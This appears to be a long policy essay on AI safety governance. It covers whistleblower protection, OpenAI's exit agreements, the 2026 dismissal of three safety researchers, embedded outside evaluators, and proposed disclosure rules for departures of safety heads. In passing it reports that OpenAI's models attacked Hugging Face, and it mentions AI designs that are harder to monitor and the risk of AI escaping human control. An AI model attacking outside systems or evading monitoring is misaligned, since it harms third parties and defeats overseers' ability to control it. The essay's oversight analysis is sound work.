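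Safety staff need protection for reporting a reasonable belief that a model is seriously dangerous, whether or not anyone has broken a law. If the rule protects them only when they are right, few will risk using it, because the evidence about AI dangers is rarely conclusive.

The rule also has to name someone useful to report to. SB 53 provides for an anonymous internal channel and for reports to directors, which could bypass a chief executive who keeps bad news from the board. Anonymity gives limited protection, because perhaps only five people have seen a particular test result, and their manager can guess which of them complained.

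The remedies under whistleblower law also have limits. Back pay may be worth much less to a safety head than the shares she loses by leaving, and reinstatement would return her to the chief executive who dismissed her. Either could take months or years, by which time the company would have released the disputed model and probably its successor. Whistleblower law can deter a dismissal or compensate for one, but only a rule requiring the board's prior consent can keep her in her post while the release decision is still open.

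### Shares in exchange for silence

Employees can also stay silent because of agreements they signed. OpenAI's exit agreements, which came to light in 2024, barred departing employees from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their equity, including vested shares, which they had already earned.

For many employees those shares were worth more than everything else they owned, so the threat could work even though OpenAI says it never carried it out. A former employee might have had a good legal argument that the company could not take back pay she had already earned, particularly if nobody had mentioned the condition when she was hired. But to test it, she would have had to sue a rich company with most of her savings at stake.

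The ban on mentioning the agreement did further damage, because a former employee who had signed could not even explain her silence. A company that gives up such terms therefore needs to release the people who have already signed and say so publicly. If it only gives a private assurance that it will not enforce them, no one else can tell whether the terms still apply.

Thirteen people signed an open letter on the "right to warn" about AI. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about the risks their employers were creating. *OpenAI #8*, a newsletter post on the letter, described it as calling for employees to have a way to act if a leading AI company is endangering safety.

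Platformer complained that the letter's signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. The criticism is fair, since readers could not judge from the letter whether the danger was real. But people bound by confidentiality agreements would have written a vague letter even if they knew of something alarming. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from the vagueness, which is a good reason to give people under such agreements somewhere to report the details.

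### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI, though none of them led it. The Wall Street Journal reported their dismissal on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI told the newspaper it had parted ways with them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it, but the Journal reported that the three had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation.

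The researchers published their letter to OpenAI's safety committees a week later, and the company answered the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes OpenAI as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni wrote that he believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term business interests.

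Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and gave their handling of information as the reason. They disagree about whether the researchers broke any rule and about the company's motive. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues describe three quite different situations, although people in the public dispute treat them as one case.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator the company brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he got no further details. He argues that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation at the time.

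Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor what the models are planning. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

According to Wang, an executive had given her access to the executive's email for recruiting. She asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department did not remove it. She then accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it to the executive within minutes. By her account, the case had nothing to do with outsiders.

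All three deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a shared board memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. The company may have been looking for the source of a leak and found other conduct that it considered a breach. That would explain why it dismissed three people for such different things, but neither side has confirmed it.

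Any company must be able to dismiss someone who reads an executive's email without permission or sends secrets to outsiders. But if the researchers' account is accurate, dismissal was a very harsh response, especially to Wang's mistake. The policies in force at the time, Korbak's messages to METR, and any approval Balesni received could settle the matter. OpenAI presumably has these documents, and its Safety and Security Committee could ask to see them without making them public.

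OpenAI's later conduct fits either account. In November, it invited METR to work inside the company, which would be strange if it wanted to punish staff simply for contacting METR. But it could have welcomed METR as an evaluator and still wanted to control what its own staff told METR.

### How whistleblower laws would treat the three

The researchers say they were doing their jobs within the rules, which makes their case harder under most kinds of whistleblower law. They do not claim to have been whistleblowers. The table compares three kinds of rule, not the text of particular statutes, and assumes the researchers' account is true.

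| What the rule protects | Korbak and METR | Balesni's work with other companies | Wang and the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of illegal acts to the authorities | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Warnings of serious danger to the authorities or inside the company | Only if he had also given such a warning and lost his job for it | The same, though his talks with board members might count | Only if an earlier warning was the real reason |
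| The same warnings to an outside evaluator | Possibly, if his messages warned of a danger | Probably not, since the other companies were not evaluators | Only if an earlier warning was the real reason |

Of the four measures, one that named outside evaluators among the people who may receive a warning would most help a researcher in Korbak's position. A law that names only public authorities, managers and internal channels would probably not cover his contact with METR, even though OpenAI had chosen METR. It is also unclear whether the EU rules cover someone who works for an American company outside the EU.

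Even the broadest rule in the table protects only warnings, not ordinary technical cooperation. An employee who sends an evaluator a training log may simply be answering a question, and the evaluator may be the one who later notices the danger. A law could protect good-faith cooperation with any evaluator the company has appointed, or the company could write down what its staff may share and ask them to get approval for the rest.

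Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for something close to the second solution, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations, because "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". This is a sensible request even if OpenAI was right to fire them. A clear rule would make a real breach easier to prove and let careful employees keep talking to evaluators without fear.

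The researchers warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which is probably true of at least some of them. People who see three colleagues lose their jobs for unexplained reasons will tend to avoid anything resembling what those colleagues did. The staff had been willing to dissent before. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on slowing AI development. If far fewer sign the next petition, fear might be the reason, but they might also like that petition less.

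The three dismissals are weaker evidence about OpenAI's models than the example of a company firing its safety head after a written objection. None of the three people was the safety head, and they have not published an objection that OpenAI received before dismissing them.

### Real secrets and convenient ones

OpenAI and its rivals do have secrets worth keeping. Publishing a test report that explains how to get a model to help with a weapon would help the people the test was meant to stop, and publishing details of a security flaw would carry a similar risk. Information about computing power or training methods is less dangerous to the public but valuable to competitors, who might use it to build equally dangerous models sooner.

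Leaks can also damage safety work directly. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article in The Information undermined their attempt to agree with other companies on limits for hard-to-monitor designs. Competitors presumably discuss such limits more openly when they expect the conversation to stay private.

A broad confidentiality policy protects a disappointing safety score as firmly as it protects a recipe for a pathogen, even though publishing the score would mostly embarrass the company and might delay a product. The people who decide what counts as sensitive are often those whom disclosure would embarrass.

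Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this secrecy also holds back the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or reject. An auditor's private verdict would therefore rest on judgement that nobody else could examine. If the evidence were public, researchers could debate it and gradually develop standards.

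In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access, and they publish their reasoning and conclusions. Cotra's objection still partly applies, since readers have to trust the evaluators about whatever they cannot see. But when information really is dangerous, readers have to trust someone's account of it, and an outsider with no shares in the company is a better choice than its chief executive.

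Much of the conflict between confidentiality and disclosure disappears if the sensitivity of the information determines who can receive it. A tester worried about biological weapons could give the full results, including the prompts that produced them, to a board committee, a government agency, or an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. The public needs to know only that the model crossed a danger threshold and that the company released it anyway. A confidentiality policy that forbids staff from disclosing even that protects the company's reputation more than it protects safety.

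### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Its conclusions, after any redactions by Anthropic |
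| METR at OpenAI | The company's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | Its findings, subject to redactions and delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff, for four months | Two reports, with limits on what employees told it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

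METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest among outside evaluators. Anthropic gave METR's staff equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

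There is some evidence that METR will disagree with a company it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the review. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended much on the missing material. Readers can therefore give less weight to a conclusion based on hidden evidence, but they still can't check it.

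OpenAI's terms are narrower. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees "tell you what you’re missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

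Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible organisations when nobody was forcing it to, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. The fear about access partly came true, although nobody has shown that the dismissals were the reason.

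OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows the company to request delays in publication. A short delay is reasonable if a report describes a security flaw that staff are still fixing. But when the company releases models only weeks apart, even a modest delay can push a warning's publication past the point when the company has replaced the model it concerns.

More seriously, Transluce's agreement forbids publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the same terms had applied in September, Transluce could not have published its findings on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before release. A model can do harm before it is released, so outsiders have good reason to want a warning while it is still used only internally.

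### Taking a concern to an evaluator

Suppose a tester at OpenAI believes her manager stopped a test early because the results looked bad. She meets someone from Apollo Research in the office and wants to tell them.

According to NPR, Apollo's evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance as a contact. OpenAI would then know that the employee had approached the evaluators, which a frightened employee wants to avoid. The company says that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not approved, but such a request also identifies the employee.

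An employee on the list can talk to Apollo, but Apollo may not be able to publish what she says. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, either OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must establish it independently. The rule has a decent justification, since employees can be mistaken and an evaluator should not publish gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some power over an allegation against its own managers.

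Apollo can still use what she said. It could ask for the test records and look for the point where the test stopped. If OpenAI refused to confirm her account, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. A tester who can point to a particular file therefore helps Apollo much more than one who reports a conversation.

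None of this protects her job, so she is relying on the evaluator to be discreet and on her employer not to work out who talked. Korbak's case will make some employees doubt whether even approved contact is safe. OpenAI could reduce that doubt by promising in writing not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions in good faith, and by letting evaluators meet staff without telling the staff's managers.

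The evaluators are not fully independent either. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who work there and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, which removes one reason to be lenient, and it will publish which requests OpenAI declined. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has some reason to avoid upsetting its host. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator whose host might one day buy it is in an awkward position.

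For an employee with a serious concern, the most useful part of the OpenAI agreements may be that Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings, which the public will never see. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This gets evidence to the directors without passing through the safety head, the head of research or the chief executive. The committee also appears willing to use its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical assessment of OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had delayed model releases.

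Unlike newspaper readers, directors who receive the findings can act on internal models and on evidence too dangerous to publish. But this route is open only some of the time. Transluce's staff are due to start in early December and stay for six weeks, and the terms of a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 are not yet final.

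## Disclosure of departures and vacancies

When the head of safety at an AI developer leaves, the public usually finds out from journalists or from the person who left. No US or EU rule specifically requires the company to announce it. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of its Preparedness post in 2024 without a public announcement, and two years later it was disputing a newspaper's report that the team no longer existed. Companies already have to report comparable changes among finance chiefs, auditors and British bankers within days. A similar rule for safety heads would impose little burden, but it would have to cover loss of authority as well as exits. Four of the nine people who left leading safety posts at OpenAI and Anthropic stayed at the company.

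### What listed companies announce

A company with shares on a US stock exchange must file a public notice, Form 8-K, when certain events happen. Item 5.02 of the form covers the departure of directors, the chief executive, the president, and the heads of finance, accounting and operations. It also covers any "named executive officer", according to Posner's *Reminder*, a note for the law firm Cooley. These officers are mostly the best-paid executives, whose pay the company must publish.

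A company has four business days to report an officer's departure. Under staff guidance from the US securities regulator, SEC (2017), that period starts when the officer gives notice of a decision to leave, even if the notice is only spoken. Talks about leaving don't count. A company must also report a termination if it takes away its chief operating officer's duties, even if he stays on with the same title and salary.

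The rule does not cover most safety heads, because they are neither on its list of officers nor among the best-paid executives. Even when an executive is covered, their departure from a safety post may go unreported, because the rule applies to the position given for them in the company's last pay filing. In 2024 Sam McCandlish gave up the post of Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic and stayed on as chief technology officer. That change would probably not have required a notice even if Anthropic had been a listed company.

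The rule also doesn't require a company to explain why an officer left, only to report the departure and its date. If a director resigns over a disagreement, however, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. The rule isn't designed to reveal vacancies either. The SEC does not require a notice under this item when an officer dies, even though the death leaves the post vacant. A company can also sometimes delay announcing a new officer, according to WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024).

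### The auditor's right of reply

The rule for auditor changes, Item 4.01, is stricter. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* explains that the company must file a separate notice within four business days, and cannot instead disclose the change in an annual report due that week.

According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the notice must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was fired, and whether the board or its audit committee approved the change. It must also disclose any disagreement in the past two financial years that the auditor would have mentioned in the audit report if it had not been resolved. The period runs up to the day the auditor left, according to the SEC. A company therefore can't avoid disclosing such a dispute by settling it just before the auditor leaves.

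The auditor then gets to reply. The company has to show the auditor its notice by the day it files, and ask for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees. Under SEC guidance, the company should also disclose if the auditor declines to write one. Under the version for small companies in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure* (2007), the auditor was to write promptly enough for the company to file the letter within ten business days of its notice. The company also had to file the letter within two business days of receiving it.

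The disclosure rule for auditor changes looks like a good model for safety heads, who might also know about a danger the company would prefer not to discuss. But the evidence on how well it works is discouraging. Burks and Stevens found that the timing of auditor firings helped predict restatements, but the disagreements that companies disclosed did not. Both sides may prefer to avoid a public argument, and an auditor who wants new clients has a reason to be polite. A rule for safety heads should therefore require dates and facts that are hard to distort, and rely less on explanations.

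### What British firms tell their regulators

In Britain, regulators individually approve the senior managers of financial firms. When a senior manager permanently leaves a post, Financial Conduct Authority rules give the firm ten business days to submit a notice called Form C. The Bank of England's *Form C* (2020) asks for the reason for the departure.

The firm must report sooner if it has dismissed or suspended the manager, or if the manager resigned while under investigation. It must then tell the regulator as soon as practicable, if possible within one business day of learning that it will have to report this. A telephone call is enough at first, though a voicemail probably isn't.

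The British rules also cover changes short of an exit. A firm must report a manager's absence of more than 12 weeks and send the regulator a revised statement of responsibilities when a manager's duties change significantly. It must give the regulator complete information regardless of any exit agreement with the manager, and failing to disclose relevant information can be a crime. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have used its old exit agreements to justify withholding information from the regulator.

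All this information goes to regulators, who can compare the firm's account with what they already know. The public doesn't see the reasons for a departure. This secrecy protects people who leave because of illness or an unproven allegation, but it also means the disclosure helps outsiders only if the regulator acts. Britain's system also relies on regulators who supervise the firms closely, and no regulator yet supervises AI developers in this way.

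### The chief risk officer bill

After Silicon Valley Bank failed, Representative Sean Casten proposed a rule specifically about vacancies. The current version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chief Risk Officer Enforcement and Accountability Act* (2025), or H.R. 1910, would write into law large banks' duty to have a chief risk officer (CRO). It would also extend that duty to companies that are not publicly traded and to banks of $50 billion or more without a holding company, and require the CRO to report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive.

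If the post became vacant, the bank would face three deadlines:

- Within 24 hours, it would have to notify its main federal regulator, those of any banks it owns, and any state agency that supervises them.
- Within seven days, it would have to send the same regulators a plan for finding and promptly hiring a well-qualified successor.
- If the post was still empty after 60 days, it would have to tell the public, including on its website, and its total assets could not exceed their level on the day the vacancy began until it filled the post.

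The bill would not require the bank to explain why the CRO left or to give the CRO a chance to comment. It also does not define a vacancy, so a bank could appoint an acting CRO on the first day and argue that the post was never vacant. However, the reference to a "well-qualified" successor suggests that the sponsors wanted a permanent one.

Casten introduced the bill on 6 March 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Financial Services the same day. Congress Docket's *Chief Risk Officer Enforcement and Accountability Act* lists no later action. Banking Dive described a 2023 version with the same deadlines, which did not become law. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

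### The bill's timetable at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's CRO post was vacant from 29 April to 27 December 2022. The table shows what the bill would have required.

| Date | What the bill would have required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2022 | Notice to regulators | Supervisors knew of the vacancy at some point and took no action |
| 6 May | A hiring plan | The bank was looking for a successor |
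| 28 June | Public notice and a cap on assets if the post was still empty | The post stayed empty for another six months |
| 27 December | End of the cap | Kim Olson started as CRO |
| 10 March 2023 | Nothing | The bank failed |

The notice to regulators would probably have changed little, because supervisors already had enough information to act. According to the Office of Rep. Sean Casten's *Casten Reintroduces Bill to Require Chief Risk Officer at Big Banks* (2025), the vacancy already broke Federal Reserve rules, but supervisors chose not to act because the bank was searching for a replacement.

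Under the bill, the public would have learned much more. The bank disclosed the gap to shareholders in its 2023 proxy statement, published at most ten weeks before it failed. With the bill in force, depositors would have known more than eight months before the failure. It is hard to say whether this would have helped. Worried customers might have pushed the bank to raise capital while it still could, or they might have started the run earlier.

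The cap on growth would have had no effect on Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 because the bank was shrinking. Customers were withdrawing money, and its assets fell from about $220 billion at the end of March to about $212 billion at the end of the year. The bank's problem was the assets it already owned, whereas a growth cap restrains a bank that is expanding recklessly.

An AI developer has no depositors who could start a run, so the main danger of quick disclosure is much smaller than at a bank. Customers might switch to a competitor and the share price might fall, but neither would make the company's models more dangerous. There is little reason to wait 60 days before announcing that a head of safety has left.

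### What AI developers must disclose now

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, including how they ensure staff follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

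These duties concern the company's rules and its accidents. Abolishing a safety officer's post that the framework names may well be a material change, but if the officer resigns, the framework stays the same and the company does not have to publish anything. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored did not mention such an officer.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law treats the loss of a safety head as an incident.

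The EU code of practice comes closest to requiring disclosure of departures. A developer that signs its safety chapter must describe in its framework who is responsible for managing the most serious risks, and must give the framework to the EU's AI Office. Once the developer updates the framework, the AI Office could notice that a responsibility has moved. The public may see only a summary, and the code sets no deadline for announcing that someone has left.

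### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic has had to follow the rules for listed companies since its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). OpenAI is now likely to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Sam Altman called the autumn of 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026).

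Anthropic now has four business days to tell investors if its chief accounting officer resigns. It has no such duty for its Responsible Scaling Officer, unless that person also holds one of the positions the rule lists or is among the executives whose pay it publishes. This is odd for a company whose prospectus warned investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such warnings mainly protect a company against lawsuits by investors. They don't oblige it to announce every change that increases the danger, although what it does announce must not mislead.

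A stock listing does even less to make departures public when the developer is part of a larger company. SEC staff apply the requirement to report changes of principal officers to the listed parent's officers, so a departure from Alphabet's Google DeepMind would not ordinarily require a notice. The same applies to xAI, whose owner, SpaceX, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

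Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If he is right, the trustees may learn that a safety head has been pushed out and be unable to do much about it, which is a reason to tell people outside the company as well.

### A rule for safety heads

A disclosure rule could apply to the same large developers as SB 53, with notices of departures and vacancies going to the agencies that already receive safety incident reports. The rule should define the posts by what their holders do. Each company would name the person who directs its tests for severe dangers, the person who advises on whether a model's protections are adequate, and the executive who monitors these risks company-wide. One person could hold all three posts. At OpenAI, the rule would probably cover Saachi Jain and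 whoever chairs the Safety Advisory Group.

Four kinds of event would require a notice.

| Event | What the regulator receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| The holder leaves the post for any reason, including death | Notice within 24 hours; the reason and relevant documents within ten business days | The name, post and date within four business days |
| The post has no permanent holder | The name of the acting head within 24 hours; a hiring plan within seven days | The acting head's name within four business days; an update after 60 days |
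| The holder loses a duty, a power, or a large part of the staff or computing | A comparison of the post before and after, within four business days | Which duties or powers moved, and to whom, within four business days |
| Someone else now directs, evaluates or can dismiss the holder | The old and new reporting lines, within four business days | The same |

The deadlines for vacancies come from Casten's bill, and the four-business-day deadline comes from Form 8-K. As under the securities rule, the period for reporting a departure would start when the person in the post gives notice or the company decides on the change, so a company couldn't wait until the person's last day.

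The company would also have to disclose whether, in the past two years, the holder had objected in writing to a release or training run and been overruled. The public would learn only that this had happened and which model was involved, while the regulator would also receive the objection and the company's answer. This disclosure could be more useful than the rest of the notice, because a dismissal after a written objection is so informative.

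Disclosing written objections could also backfire, because a chief executive who knows they may become public will prefer to hear them in conversation. To make that harder, the rule could require the safety leader to record a view, for or against, before each major release. A missing record would then be a breach, and nobody would have to decide whether a particular concern was serious enough to put in writing.

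The person leaving would see the notice before the company published it and could reply within ten business days. The company would have two more days to publish the reply and could remove only details that would help someone misuse a model or break into a system. If the person thought the company had removed too much, the regulator would decide. No exit agreement could restrict the reply or what the person told the regulator.

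Most replies would probably be bland, because people who leave one AI company often want to work for another, just as auditors want new clients. The right to reply is mainly useful in the rare case when the company's account is false. It may also deter some false accounts, since the company would know that the person who left could answer.

### Three difficult cases

The first test of the notice is a reorganisation in which nobody leaves. When OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese in July 2026, the notice would have shown whom the safety head reported to before and after, and who could dismiss her. When OpenAI divided the Preparedness team's work a few weeks later, a second notice would have named the person now responsible for combining the results on biology, hacking and self-improving AI. Readers would have had the facts that mattered even if the Financial Times and OpenAI still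 disagreed about whether to call this disbanding a team.

AI companies reorganise often, and if they had to report every change, people would soon ignore the notices. The rule should exempt new team names, office moves and transfers of a few testers. The hardest threshold to set is for cuts to safety teams' staff and computing. A drop of more than a quarter within six months might be reasonable, though companies would be tempted to keep cuts just below any threshold.

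Suppose a safety head leaves because she is seriously ill and doesn't want anyone to know. The public notice would give only her name, her post and the date, and she could decline to comment. But if people without complaints routinely added a friendly sentence, her silence would look suspicious. It would be better for the regulator to offer a confidential interview to everyone who leaves such a post. If it always does so, no one can infer anything about a person's reasons from the offer, and the public notice can simply state that she was offered an interview. She could tell the regulator that her reasons were medical without giving details.

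Privacy also matters to people whom a company has accused of misconduct. The British approach seems right, since the allegation goes to the regulator quickly but stays out of the public notice. OpenAI publicly said it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for mishandling information, and they have had to defend themselves without a neutral body to examine the documents. A confidential filing would have given such a body the material to review.

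If a company renamed the post, replacing its "head of preparedness" with a "vice president of model readiness" who did the same work, the rule would still apply because it is based on duties. A company could also keep an official safety head to satisfy the regulator while someone in research did the actual work. The rule could prevent this by requiring the named person to sign the test report for each major model. If the signature was a formality, a regulator or outside evaluator could find out fairly quickly by asking that person about the tests.

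If a developer split the duties among five people, it would still have to list all five by name, and the split would count as a loss of authority for the person who used to hold all the duties.

### Whether a vacancy should delay releases

Casten's bill penalizes long vacancies. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be to let it keep selling its existing models but bar it from releasing a more capable one while the post is empty. This would give the company a strong reason to train a deputy and hire quickly. It would also prevent a repeat of what happened at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors saw a vacancy that broke the rules and let it continue.

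A strict rule would bar a developer from releasing a more capable model if its top safety post stayed vacant beyond a 60-day grace period. Under that rule, the ten-month vacancy at the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team that began in 2025 would have blocked such releases for roughly eight months. Yet OpenAI's safety procedure seems to have worked without a permanent head of Preparedness, at least for ChatGPT agent.

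A freeze would also create strange incentives. A rival could delay a competitor's next model by hiring its safety head. A company in a hurry would look for an acceptable candidate who could start immediately, and that person may not be the one most likely to object. Some new releases are also safer than the models they replace. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra to fix its behaviour, and a ban on the corrected version would have left customers using GPT-6 Astra for longer.

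A safety head who could freeze releases by resigning would be hard to ignore. This might be the strongest protection anyone has proposed for the post, but she could use it only once, and only by leaving. The power to delay a particular release gives her the same protection more precisely and lets her stay.

Requiring a signature makes more sense than requiring a permanent appointment. A company could not release a more capable model unless someone with the full authority of the post had signed the test report. An acting head could sign for up to six months if the board had approved the appointment and the person was not also responsible for the product or for research. After six months, an outside evaluator would also have to review the tests. Under this rule, OpenAI could have kept releasing models in 2025, but it would have had to state publicly who was accountable for them.

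A company should need the same signature before it uses a much more capable model internally. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without a new product launch, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered the danger.
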